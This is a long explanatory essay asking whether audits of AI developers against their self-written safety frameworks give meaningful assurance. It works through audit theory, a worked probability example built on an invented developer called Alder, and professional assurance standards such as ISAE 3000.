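# Can audits of AI developers against their own safety policies give meaningful assurance?

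## What does it mean to audit a company against rules it wrote itself?

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents on how they assess and manage the severe risks those models might pose, such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or an AI system that escapes human control. These documents are usually called *safety frameworks*. Anthropic's is its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is its Frontier Safety Framework. Auditors are starting to check whether companies follow their frameworks, which means applying rules that the companies themselves wrote.

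How much assurance a passed audit gives depends on which question the auditor set out to answer. People use "audit" here to cover at least four different questions, and a company can do well on one and badly on another.

### What an audit is

In an audit, someone independent compares evidence with requirements. INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), the common reference for national audit offices, describes auditing as systematically and objectively gathering and weighing evidence to determine whether the facts match existing criteria. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, defines it similarly. Its definition, as reproduced by the European Union Agency for Railways, also requires auditors to document the process and to have no responsibility for what they examine.

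The requirements an auditor checks against are called the *audit criteria*. In an audit of a company's accounts, the company prepares the accounts, and the auditor checks them against accounting standards that somebody else wrote. The evidence is invoices, contracts and bank records. When an auditor checks an AI developer against its own safety framework, the developer has written the criteria by which its conduct is judged.

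An audit involves an *auditee* (the organisation under audit), an *auditor* who examines it, and the people who rely on the auditor's report. For AI developers, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists governments, customers, the public and rival developers among those people, along with the company's own board, senior managers and employees who don't work on the framework. None of them can see whether the staff who run the framework follow it. Rivals have a particular reason to care, since some developers define the risk they will accept partly by what their competitors have already released.

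ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) distinguish first-party audits, which an organisation conducts on itself, from second-party audits, conducted by a customer or other interested party, and third-party audits, such as those for certification or under a statute. Most of the debate about auditing AI developers concerns third-party audits.

Homewood and colleagues use compliance "review" for a check that a company commissions against rules it adopted voluntarily, and they associate "audit" with legal obligations and more formal procedure. This distinction has become hard to make because a company can now be legally required to follow a safety framework it wrote itself. Here, *compliance audit* means any check of whether a company did what the criteria require of it.

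### What a safety framework contains

The core of a typical framework is a promise that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, the developer will take certain precautions before going further.

The "if" part is a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the developer adds protection. In Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at the point where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could give them. The developer runs *evaluations* to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. These might be question sets on laboratory work, or trials that compare novices with and without the model.

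The precautions are *safeguards*. Some prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copied them could run the model. Others keep ordinary users from accessing the dangerous ability. *Decision rules* require the developer to hold back the release or stop training when a model crosses a threshold and the safeguards aren't ready. Frameworks also specify who inside the company makes decisions and who is responsible for oversight.

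Not every framework has all of these parts. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, helped popularise such frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve included measures to limit misuse after release. Nine had capability thresholds, nine set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

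Frameworks began as voluntary documents. Anthropic published one in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December. They spread after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies committed to publishing one. They have since entered the law. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must maintain a framework, and California requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one.

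The policies also keep changing, so an auditor has to know which version was in force on the day in question. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected 43 versions from the twelve developers, including some that a company had replaced without changing the version label. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine numbered versions of Anthropic's framework, four of them dated between February and May 2026. An audit of Anthropic's conduct over the first five months of that year would have to use five successive versions.

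### Four questions an audit can answer

| | Question | Evidence | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the framework address everything it must? | The text of the framework | The *minimum contents*: the topics that a law obliges a framework to cover |
| Compliance | Did the company do what it promised? | Test records, decisions, interviews with staff | The framework |
| Adequacy | If the company followed the framework, would risk stay acceptably low? | The framework, and what experts know about the danger | A level of acceptable risk |
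| Outcome | Is the risk in fact low? | The models, the safeguards and how people use them | The same level of acceptable risk |

An invented example shows how the answers can differ. Alder is a small AI developer whose framework consists of one promise. Before it releases a model, Alder will test whether the model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and it will not release any model that scores above 70 out of 100. Alder trains a model, tests it a week before launch, records a score of 55 and releases it.

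Alder complied. The auditor finds the test log, checks that it predates the launch, confirms the score, and has nothing to object to.

An auditor can, however, check a framework's coverage just by comparing it with the law. If the law requires developers to address cyberattacks as well as biological weapons, Alder's framework falls short because it doesn't cover cyberattacks.

To judge adequacy, the auditor has to look at the test itself, which is a multiple-choice quiz on textbook biology. Specialists doubt that it would identify a model that can talk a beginner through the practical steps in a laboratory, and nobody at Alder can explain why the limit is 70 and not 40. Alder could fully keep its promise for years and still release a dangerous model.

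But this particular model may pose little risk because it is bad at biology. Also, if Alder had forgotten the test and released the same model, it would have failed to comply with its policy without leaving the public worse off.

A framework's adequacy is easy to confuse with the outcome, which is whether the risk is in fact acceptable. A framework is adequate if following it would keep risk acceptable. We can therefore infer that the risk is acceptable if we know both that the framework is adequate and that the company followed it, but not if we know only one of these.

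The literature on AI safety frameworks drew these distinctions early on. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) separates the question of whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it from the question of whether the company will follow it. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, but they count how a company implements its framework as part of adequacy, so they draw the line slightly differently. Public auditors have long made a similar distinction. In INTOSAI's scheme, a compliance audit checks whether an activity conforms to the rules that govern it, while a performance audit checks whether a programme is economical, efficient and effective.

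Companies have used this distinction to limit what they promise. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic committed to a third-party review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, promised annual external audits of its compliance with its framework, as well as outside expert advice on its capability and safeguards assessments. Alder would pass a review of the kind Anthropic described.

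Auditors need a standard for acceptable risk to judge either adequacy or outcome. No general standard existed when Alaga and colleagues wrote, so each developer set its own. Outcome is also hard to judge because the frameworks mostly deal with catastrophes, which Alaga and colleagues take to mean events with at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage. An auditor can infer very little about the likelihood of such an event from a year without one. Auditors can test models and safeguards directly, but they mostly have to infer the level of risk from adequacy and compliance.

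### How sure the auditor is

*Assurance* is the justified confidence that an independent check gives the people who rely on it. INTOSAI distinguishes two levels. For reasonable assurance, the auditor states that the organisation complied in all material respects, while for limited assurance, the auditor reports only that the work done found no sign of a breach. INTOSAI says that no audit can provide absolute assurance.

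How much confidence an auditor can offer depends heavily on access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of leading developers. The lowest level consists of time-limited audits that focus on a particular system and rely on information from the company. The highest consists of continuous checks that could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues placed the best practice of early 2026 at the lowest level and considered the top two not yet feasible.

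How certain an auditor is of a finding is separate from what question the audit answers. With complete access to Alder's records, an auditor could be almost certain that Alder ran its quiz before the launch. That would be strong assurance about compliance, but it wouldn't show whether the quiz was any good.

### Where criteria come from

Audit criteria have four main sources. A legislature can set them, as with the minimum contents of a safety framework. A standards body can write them, as ISO does for quality or environmental management. The auditor can choose them, as in an INTOSAI category of engagement, usual in performance audits, where the auditor selects both the subject and the criteria. The organisation being audited can also write them. ISO's guidelines allow this, listing an organisation's own policies and processes among the criteria an audit may use, alongside standards and legal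 requirements. An auditor still has to consider whether the criteria are suitable, for instance whether they are complete and neutral.

Most audits draw their criteria from more than one source. ISO's guidelines allow criteria to be used "separately or in combination", and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge developers against their own stated policies, applicable regulation and industry best practice. California's law combines sources differently. The legislature sets the topics, the developer fills in the content, and the law then binds the developer to what it wrote.

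Even an audit that seems only to check a company against its own words usually involves the auditor's own judgment. Homewood and colleagues describe three approaches. The reviewer can apply the framework as it stands, translate it into specific controls and check each one, or translate it into processes and judge how mature each is. Under the second approach, Alder's promise to test "a model" before release might become three controls: a named person signed off the result, the result reached the people who decided on the launch, and the version Alder tested is the version it released. Alder never wrote down the last condition, but developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, and a test of an earlier version might be weak evidence about the released one. The auditor therefore has to choose whether to add that condition as a criterion.

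Besides safety frameworks, AI developers write *behaviour specifications*, which set out how a model should act, such as when it should refuse a request or whose instructions it should put first. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models are examples. An auditor would assess compliance mainly by sampling the model's answers and comparing them with the specification. Even if the model complied perfectly, the auditor would still have to ask whether the specification describes a model that anyone should want.

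## If the developer writes the criteria, what does a clean audit report show?

A clean report from a compliance audit shows that the auditor found the company following its own rules. Critics doubt that this is worth much, because a company can write rules it was going to follow anyway.

### The charge

Brittney Gallagher wrote *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* for The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. She cites a remark by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that AI companies shouldn't get to grade their own homework. She adds that the companies also write the standards they are graded against, and she thinks those standards are largely inadequate.

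Hiring an outside auditor addresses Adler's complaint, since the company no longer grades itself, but not Gallagher's, since the auditor still applies the company's criteria. People often conflate the two complaints. For example, a piece in Fortune (2026) uses the homework comparison to argue for the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that would license outside verifiers. But those verifiers would judge whether frameworks actually keep catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds, which is an adequacy review rather than a compliance audit.

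Gallagher's main example is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published shortly before SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, took effect. She describes it as much thinner than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. She argues that an auditor would probably conclude that Anthropic had followed it, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. She infers that motive from the text. A company might also write a thin document out of ordinary legal caution, because breaking it now carries a penalty.

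Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. The developer writes the criteria, and it can interpret and change them.
2. The developer gains from a clean report, and it loses time or money whenever a criterion holds back a product.
3. Nobody outside the developer makes sure that the criteria are demanding.
4. So the developer will tend to write criteria that it would meet whether or not its safeguards were adequate.
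5. If a company would probably pass either way, its passing is hardly any evidence that its safeguards are adequate.
6. So a clean report gives readers hardly any reason to think that the safeguards are adequate.

Premise 5 follows from probability theory, so the dispute is about the other premises. Premise 4 is a claim about how companies tend to behave, and it could be false of a particular company even if premises 1 to 3 are true.

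Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has given some direct testimony for premise 2. He said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors kept building. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure. Gallagher, who reports his account, also cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers who pay for training runs would not tolerate commitments that cut into returns.

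### Five ways to write criteria that are easy to pass

Suppose Alder, the invented developer whose biology quiz has a limit of 70 out of 100, wants to be sure of passing its audits.

A developer that writes its own criteria can set a threshold that few models will ever reach. It could raise the threshold score from 70 to 95, or keep it at 70 and either make the questions much harder or test the model without the tools its users will have.

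The developer can narrow the scope of its criteria. For example, if Alder promises to test a model before release, that promise doesn't cover its own staff using the model for months before the launch.

Discretionary wording can also produce a clean report, because an auditor can't find a breach of a clause that only says what the company "may" do. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 framework that it "may also solicit external expert input" before making final decisions about a model's capabilities and safeguards. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes nearly the same words as an example of a commitment that nobody can meaningfully audit. Homewood and colleagues worry that a compliance review of such clauses becomes box-ticking, since almost anything the company does will satisfy them. They would rather companies named the conditions that trigger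 a consultation.

Alder can keep the final say on how its framework is interpreted. If a model scores 75 with web access and 60 without it, Alder can say that the framework always referred to the score without web access. Similarly, when critics said that OpenAI had released a model without the safeguards its framework required, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous". Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a disagreement before a model is released.

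Finally, Alder can change the criteria before a model fails them. If it expects its next model to score 80, it can raise the limit to 85 before the test, and the auditor will apply the new limit. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". A developer that learns its test is poor ought to change it, so a revision isn't proof of bad faith. But an auditor who only checks compliance has no reason to ask why the criteria changed.

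A careful reader of the framework can spot a generous threshold, a narrow scope or a discretionary clause. It is harder to allow for the developer's power to interpret or rewrite the framework, because they can use it to make a strict text easy to pass after everyone has read it.

### How much a clean report should change anyone's mind

Premise 5 is easier to see with numbers. All the numbers here are invented.

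Before any audit, a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer's safeguards are adequate. If the criterion is demanding, a developer with adequate safeguards gets a clean report 90% of the time, and a developer with inadequate ones gets it 20% of the time. If the criterion is weak, those figures are 98% and 93%.

Suppose 100 of 200 developers have adequate safeguards. Under the demanding criterion, 90 of those 100 and 20 of the others get clean reports, so a clean report should raise the reader's belief that a developer has adequate safeguards from 50% to about 82% (90 of 110). Under the weak criterion, 98 of the 100 and 93 of the others get clean reports, so the reader's belief should rise to about 51% (98 of 191).

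| Criterion | Clean report if safeguards are adequate | Clean report if they are inadequate | Belief that they are adequate after a clean report | The same belief after a failed audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Weak | 98% | 93% | 51% | 22% |

An audit result multiplies the odds that a developer is adequate by how many times as likely that result is for an adequate developer as for an inadequate one. For a clean report, that factor is 90/20 = 4.5 with the demanding criterion and 98/93, or about 1.05, with the weak one.

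A failed audit is more informative than a clean one, even when the criteria are weak. Only nine of the 200 developers fail the weak criterion, two with adequate safeguards and seven without. A failure should therefore raise a reader's probability that the safeguards are inadequate from 50% to 7/9, or about 78%. A developer that can't keep easy rules it wrote for itself probably has other problems too.

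This asymmetry is a reason to run compliance audits even when the criteria are poor. But only seven of the 100 inadequate developers fail the weak criterion, while 80 fail the demanding one. The 78% figure also depends on the assumption that developers with bad safeguards break easy rules more often than developers with good ones. If most failures were missing signatures and late paperwork, spread evenly across companies, a failure would be little evidence of bad safeguards.

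### Why a developer would choose the weak criterion

Suppose half of all developers use the demanding criterion, half use the weak one, and readers can't tell which one a developer used. On average, a developer gets a clean report 94% of the time if its safeguards are adequate and 56.5% of the time if they aren't. A reader who sees a clean report should therefore put the probability that the safeguards are adequate at about 62%.

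Readers now see the same 62% chance of adequate safeguards behind every clean report. A developer with inadequate safeguards gets a clean report 93% of the time under the weak criterion, against 20% under the demanding one. A developer with adequate safeguards gains a little from the weak criterion too, since it passes 98% of the time instead of 90% and avoids any delays the demanding criterion would have caused, so both have a reason to choose the weak one. As more of them do, readers who understand the situation trust a clean report less, until they put the chance of adequate safeguards at 51%, the correct figure when every developer uses the weak criterion. Readers who don't understand it go on treating the report as a sign of safety.

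The incentives change if readers can judge how strict the criteria are. A developer with adequate safeguards can expect readers to be about 75% confident in it after an audit against the demanding criterion, averaged over passes and failures, compared with 51% for the weak criterion. For a developer with inadequate safeguards, the averages are 25% and 49%. Only the developer with adequate safeguards gains by choosing the demanding criterion, so the choice is evidence about the safeguards. Readers who see a developer choose the weak criterion should trust that developer less than they did before the audit.

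This sorting works only if developers know whether their own safeguards are adequate, which is often unclear for AI, and if customers or governments act on what they believe. It also needs someone to judge the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* marks twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Alaga and colleagues designed their rubric, with grades from A to F, partly to set off a "race to the top". In a 2025 post titled *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*, Adler argues instead for minimum safety practices that would "lift up the floor". A grade also describes a framework's text on one day, and the developer can still reinterpret or replace that text.

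### The case for letting developers write the criteria

The defence of self-written criteria doesn't depend on trusting the companies. It depends on asking who else could write better ones.

Developers know their systems best because they have the training records and the staff who built the model, and they can test it for months before outsiders see it. Gallagher grants that this was a reasonable case for letting the companies lead.

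AI also changes faster than legislatures can write rules. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% on a test of abstract reasoning, and the "Deep Think" mode that Google updated in February 2026 scored 84.6%, figures that Gallagher cites while making a different point. A legislature that had written a limit around the older model's abilities would have had to start again. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, has argued on similar grounds that SB 53 is better for prescribing so little, because policymakers can't define the best standards for something that changes this quickly. Gallagher reports this view and thinks Ball is probably right that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards.

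There are no agreed benchmarks yet that could replace the companies' own criteria. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights makes this point in support of an Illinois law that requires audits of developers against their own frameworks. If experts still dispute how to measure safety, an auditor who judged whether a framework was adequate would largely be giving an opinion, but an auditor can already check whether a company kept its promises. Technology trade groups cited the same lack of benchmarks to argue that it was too early to require any audit.

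These points don't refute any of the argument's six steps. They bear on premise 1, and they suggest that having the developer write the criteria is the best available option, even if it isn't a good one. They do little to weaken premise 4, because a developer that knows enough to write the best test also knows enough to write one it is sure to pass.

Coglianese and Lazer (2003) give a more careful version of this defence in *Management-Based Regulation*. They distinguish three ways a government can step in. It can tell firms which technology to use, limit the harm they cause, or require them to plan how they will control their own risks, which the paper calls management-based regulation. Dictating technology works when firms are alike and their methods are stable, and limiting harm works when the government can measure it easily. When firms differ or change quickly and the harm is hard to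 measure, the firms' own knowledge is most valuable, and letting them plan their own controls may be the best option left. Severe AI risk seems to fit that description, since models change every few months and nobody can measure the harm from catastrophes that haven't happened.

But Coglianese and Lazer also work out when firms will plan honestly. Call the cost of planning *C* and the firm's net payoff from carrying out its plan *M*. The firm learns *M* only after it has planned, so beforehand it goes by the expected value, E(*M*). What the government has to enforce depends on the signs of two quantities:

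| Is planning worth it to the firm? | Is carrying out the plan worth it to the firm? | What the government must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes: E(*M*) − *C* > 0 | Yes: *M* > 0 | Nothing |
| No: E(*M*) − *C* < 0 | Yes: *M* > 0 | Planning |
| Yes: E(*M*) − *C* > 0 | No: *M* < 0 | Carrying out the plan |
| No: E(*M*) − *C* < 0 | No: *M* < 0 | Both |

In the top two rows, premise 2 fails where it matters, because the firm's interests are close enough to the public's that it will carry out a good plan once it has one. Massachusetts relied on this overlap of interests when it required firms to plan reductions in toxic chemicals but did not require them to follow the plans. About 80% of the facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified.

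Coglianese and Lazer think the bottom row is probably the most common. In that row, firms will tend to write plans that minimise their own costs if the government can't evaluate the planning. A compliance audit of a self-written framework enforces only how the plan is carried out, so their model predicts roughly what Gallagher alleges, even if no one is dishonest.

Enforcement can even make the planning worse. In one of their examples, a firm has a 10% chance of discovering an improvement worth $1 million to it, so planning is worth $100,000 on average. If there is also a 10% chance of discovering a measure that helps only the public and that the regulator will force the firm to pay $2 million for, planning loses $100,000 on average, and the firm does better not to plan. Similarly, a law that binds a developer to whatever it promises gives it a reason to promise less, unless the law also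 sets substantial requirements for the framework itself.

The record in food safety is mixed. Under rules from 1996, American meat and poultry plants had to analyse their own hazards and set their own control limits. The US Department of Agriculture looked closely at 47 plants in 2000 and 2001 and found that 42 had incomplete hazard analyses. Yet *Salmonella* contamination fell by 10% to 60%, depending on the product. The incomplete plans may still have helped, but these figures come from a simple before-and-after comparison, and the department was also enforcing its own *Salmonella* limits at the time.

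If the government must approve the rules a firm writes, the rules can draw on the firm's knowledge without giving it the final say. In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, Braithwaite (1982) proposed that each company write its own rules and the government ratify them, after which breaking them would be an offence. Each company would also have an internal compliance group, whose director would have to tell the regulator if management ignored violations. Ayres and Braithwaite developed the idea in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They expected firms to find cheaper and more effective controls than a government would, and to obey rules more readily if they had written them.

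Enforced self-regulation directly answers premise 3, because someone outside the company checks how demanding the criteria are. But the answer is only as good as that outsider's review before ratifying the criteria. As Gallagher describes SB 53, California adopted the enforcement part of this model but let the companies decide the substance of the rules.

### What an audit does besides producing a report

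Homewood and colleagues defend compliance reviews without disputing the premises. Even if a clean report is little evidence that a policy is adequate, the review may make the company behave better. People tend to perform better when they expect an audit. Reviewers may notice breaches the company has overlooked, and employees sometimes tell an outsider things they haven't told senior managers. The findings would also give the company's board, and bodies such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, something to act on. Rivals who can see that the company takes its precautions may feel less pressure to release untested models.

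Much of the evidence for these benefits comes from audits in other industries. The benefits are also worth less if the framework is weak, since the public gains little when Alder runs a bad quiz more reliably.

The same researchers list the drawbacks of reviews. Reviewers see sensitive information, and one study they cite counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Reviews take money and staff time, which is hardest on small developers. Employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, or because a large part of their pay depends on the company's value. They may also worry about legal exposure, since a review showing that the company knew of a danger and did nothing could help establish negligence. Companies can reduce some of these problems, for example by logging which files reviewers open and making interviews anonymous.

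Reviewers can also be wrong, which makes a clean report less informative even when the criteria are strict. An auditor that wants to keep a large client, or that sells it other services, has a reason to be lenient, although leniency could damage its reputation. In the invented example, suppose the criterion is demanding but the auditor overlooks half of all failures. Developers with adequate safeguards now get clean reports 95% of the time and developers without them 60% of the time, so a clean report raises the probability that a developer's safeguards are adequate to 61% instead of 82%.

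### When having a policy starts to count as having a result

So far the example has considered only whether readers can judge how strict the criteria are. Studies of American corporate law suggest that even expert readers may stop trying.

In the United States, a company that breaks the law can often reduce its liability by showing that it had an "effective" internal compliance programme. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), argues that the signs of an effective programme are easy to mimic, and that courts and regulators struggle to tell afterwards whether a programme worked. A firm that profits from misconduct can therefore buy the training courses and the ethics code and carry on with it. Firms that sincerely want to obey the law have to buy the same things, because they face harsh penalties without them. She concludes from the evidence available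 then that internal compliance programmes did little to deter misconduct and may have been largely for show.

Krawiec also explains why the power to interpret matters so much by comparing a law to an incomplete contract, in which the parties keep settling the meaning of the terms after they sign. Companies, their lawyers and their compliance staff do most of that work because they have the most at stake in the meaning. This supports premise 4 even where a legislature has written some of the criteria. She doesn't claim that cooperative regulation always fails, and she thinks most managers are sincere.

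Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested a related idea on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Employers had responded to civil rights law by creating grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies, and judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of these structures that the employer hadn't discriminated. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on the structures without scrutinising them. Judges may look less hard at cases that are already weak, which could explain part of that gap, but it doesn't easily explain the trend in the 2011 study.

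This is evidence for premise 3, since the courts were supposed to be the outside check. An auditor with access to a company's test logs can see much more than a judge. However, Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiffs had little clout and when the judge had to rule on something about the organisation that nobody could observe directly. Whether a developer's safeguards would stop a catastrophe is very hard to observe, and the people a catastrophe would hurt take no part in the audit.

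## Do professional assurance standards accept criteria written by the audited company?

Professional assurance standards accept criteria written by the audited company, but the auditor must first judge whether the criteria are suitable and normally has to refuse the work if they are not. The accounting profession adopted this rule before AI developers wrote safety frameworks, because accountants also give assurance on subjects that have no official criteria, such as customer satisfaction.

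The most general rules for such work are in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), published by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for accountants in many countries. ISAE 3000 covers assurance about anything except past financial information, so an accountant could use it to check a statement such as "Alder followed its safety framework in 2026". Other professionals can use it too if they meet equally demanding rules on ethics and quality control. An AI auditor who doesn't claim to follow ISAE 3000 has no duty to apply it unless a law or contract requires it.

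### What makes criteria suitable

Auditors need criteria because without them, the IAASB says, "any conclusion is open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding". For example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by the complaints it resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months. The same customers could look satisfied on one measure but not the other.

*Suitable criteria* have five characteristics:

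| Characteristic | What the criteria must achieve |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The resulting information helps its intended readers make decisions |
| Completeness | The information leaves out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions |
| Reliability | Different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances |
| Neutrality | The information is free from bias |
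| Understandability | The intended readers can understand the information |

Because the characteristics refer to the intended readers, criteria can be suitable for one audience but not another. For example, the IAASB notes that criteria required by a regulator may not suit a broader group of readers. How much weight each characteristic gets is a matter of professional judgment, but vague descriptions of expectations are never suitable criteria.

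The IAASB doesn't bar anyone, including the audited company, from writing the criteria. Criteria may come from a law, an expert body, an industry group, a book or a commercial product, or be designed for the particular engagement. But the source affects how much work the auditor has to do. Auditors may presume that criteria are suitable if they come from law, or from a recognised expert body that follows a transparent process, unless something suggests otherwise. They can't presume this about a company's own criteria.

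It is less clear whether the presumption applies when a law requires a developer to follow a framework that the developer wrote. The framework then has legal force, although no legislator chose its thresholds. Because the presumption applies to criteria that law "prescribes", the more natural reading is that it covers the minimum contents the law requires, but not the promises the developer writes to meet that requirement.

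Criteria designed for one engagement are unsuitable if they make the auditor's report misleading to its intended readers. The IAASB considers it desirable for those readers, or the party that hired the auditor, to acknowledge that the criteria suit the readers' purposes. This is a weak safeguard, since the company's own management may have hired the auditor. Without this acknowledgment, the auditor may have to examine the criteria more closely but doesn't have to reject them.

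### When the auditor has to say no

An auditor who follows ISAE 3000 must consider whether the criteria are suitable before accepting the work. If they aren't and the client won't fix them, the auditor must decline unless a law requires the audit. In that case, the auditor can do the audit but can't describe it as an ISAE engagement.

The auditor also has to decide whether the engagement has a "rational purpose". This includes considering who selected the criteria and how much room there is for bias in applying them. The IAASB thinks a rational purpose is more likely if the intended readers helped choose the criteria. It also wants auditors to consider whether the report will reach people beyond those readers, and whether the client plans to use the auditor's name inappropriately.

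Sometimes the problem comes to light only after the work has started. The auditor must then consider withdrawing. An auditor who stays can't issue a clean report and has three other options:

- a *qualified conclusion*, which is favourable except for a stated problem
- an *adverse conclusion*, which is unfavourable overall
- a *disclaimer*, in which the auditor declines to reach a conclusion

If unsuitable criteria are likely to mislead readers, the auditor should issue a qualified or adverse conclusion, depending on how serious and widespread the problem is.

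An auditor can therefore issue an adverse report on a company that kept every promise it made. Suppose Alder's auditor discovers that, before finalizing the biology quiz, Alder removed the questions on which its models did best. Alder has still released no model that scored above 70, but the criterion now produces biased information. If the bias is serious enough, the correct conclusion is adverse.

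This partly answers the complaint that nobody outside the developer makes sure that its criteria are demanding. The auditor has to check whether a report based on those criteria would mislead readers, but a company can pass with undemanding criteria if it makes a modest enough claim. Alder's quiz is a poor basis for the claim that "Alder manages biological risk responsibly", because the quiz ignores most of what readers would want to know about that risk. It could be a good basis for the claim that "Alder released no model that scored above 70 on its quiz". The suitability test would stop Alder from making the first claim with an auditor's backing, but it wouldn't make Alder write a better quiz.

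The test also depends on the auditor's expertise. Only someone who knows how people make pathogens could tell whether the quiz leaves out something important. The IAASB lets auditors bring in such experts, but the auditor alone remains responsible for the conclusion.

### How much the auditor can claim

ISAE 3000 uses the same two levels as INTOSAI, reasonable and limited assurance. The auditor accepts a higher risk of a wrong conclusion with limited assurance, which usually involves smaller samples, more reliance on asking staff and less testing of internal controls. The auditor must state in the report that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance, but the work must still increase readers' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

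The IAASB states that criteria unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance. Failing to find enough evidence for a reasonable assurance opinion is also not a valid reason for an auditor to switch to limited assurance.

Companies can also commission *agreed-upon procedures*, which provide no assurance. The client and the accountant agree on a list of steps, and the accountant carries them out and reports the facts without drawing a conclusion. For Alder, the accountant might write "we compared the logged scores of three released models with the limit of 70, and none exceeded it". In an assurance engagement, the auditor decides what to examine and may need to do more if something unexpected turns up. In agreed-upon procedures, the steps are settled in advance, so if they don't include checking whether Alder tested the versions it released, the accountant can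 report three good scores without finding out.

Such a report can be honest and useful to a reader who knows what questions to ask. Other readers may see an accounting firm's name and wrongly assume that the firm approved of something.

### The same question in sustainability reports and management systems

The IAASB has since written a separate standard, ISSA 5000, for assurance on sustainability reports, in which companies describe matters such as their environmental impact. According to FM magazine's *IAASB approves new global sustainability assurance standard*, ISSA 5000 is set to replace ISAE 3000 as the preferred framework for this work. It applies to reporting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 (IAASB, *ISSA 5000 FAQ Relevant to European Union*, 2025), so it has no track record yet.

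Although companies can often use official frameworks for sustainability reporting, the IAASB's *Proposed ISSA 5000*, a 2023 consultation draft, also covered information prepared under "other suitable criteria". Ciferi, a vendor and not a standard-setter, reads the final version as covering criteria that the reporting company developed itself. The auditor still has to assess whether the criteria are suitable, which the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) covers in its chapter on identifying and assessing risks.

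ISO's guidelines are about auditing management systems, the structures and processes by which an organisation sets policies and pursues its objectives, so an organisation's own policies are natural criteria. The 2018 edition listed policies specified by "relevant interested parties" among the possible criteria, and the 2026 edition expressly adds those specified by the organisation itself. The change looks more like a clarification than a new permission, since the older list already included processes that the organisation had defined.

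Audit criteria are requirements. In the 2025 draft of the new edition, ISO defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory", where "generally implied" means customary for the organisation and those with an interest in it. A written promise in a safety framework is a stated requirement, but an unwritten expectation could also count. If AI developers customarily test the version of a model they are about to release, an auditor could argue that Alder must do so too, even though its framework doesn't mention it.

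Under ISO's draft auditing guidelines, the person who manages the audit programme defines the criteria for each audit, and the client who requested the audit approves the programme. In an internal audit, that client can be the organisation being audited. Evaluating whether the management system is suitable and adequate is an optional objective. ISAE 3000, by contrast, always requires the auditor to judge whether the criteria are suitable. ISO's guidelines are recommendations, while certification bodies follow a separate standard with binding requirements.

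### How SAS 70 reports came to look like certificates

American accountants have already dealt with a popular type of report that used criteria chosen by the company. In 1992, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70), which covered companies that process data for others, such as payroll firms. If a manufacturer outsources its payroll, the manufacturer's auditor needs to know whether the payroll firm's figures are trustworthy. Under SAS 70, one auditor could examine the payroll firm's internal controls and share a report with the auditors of all its customers.

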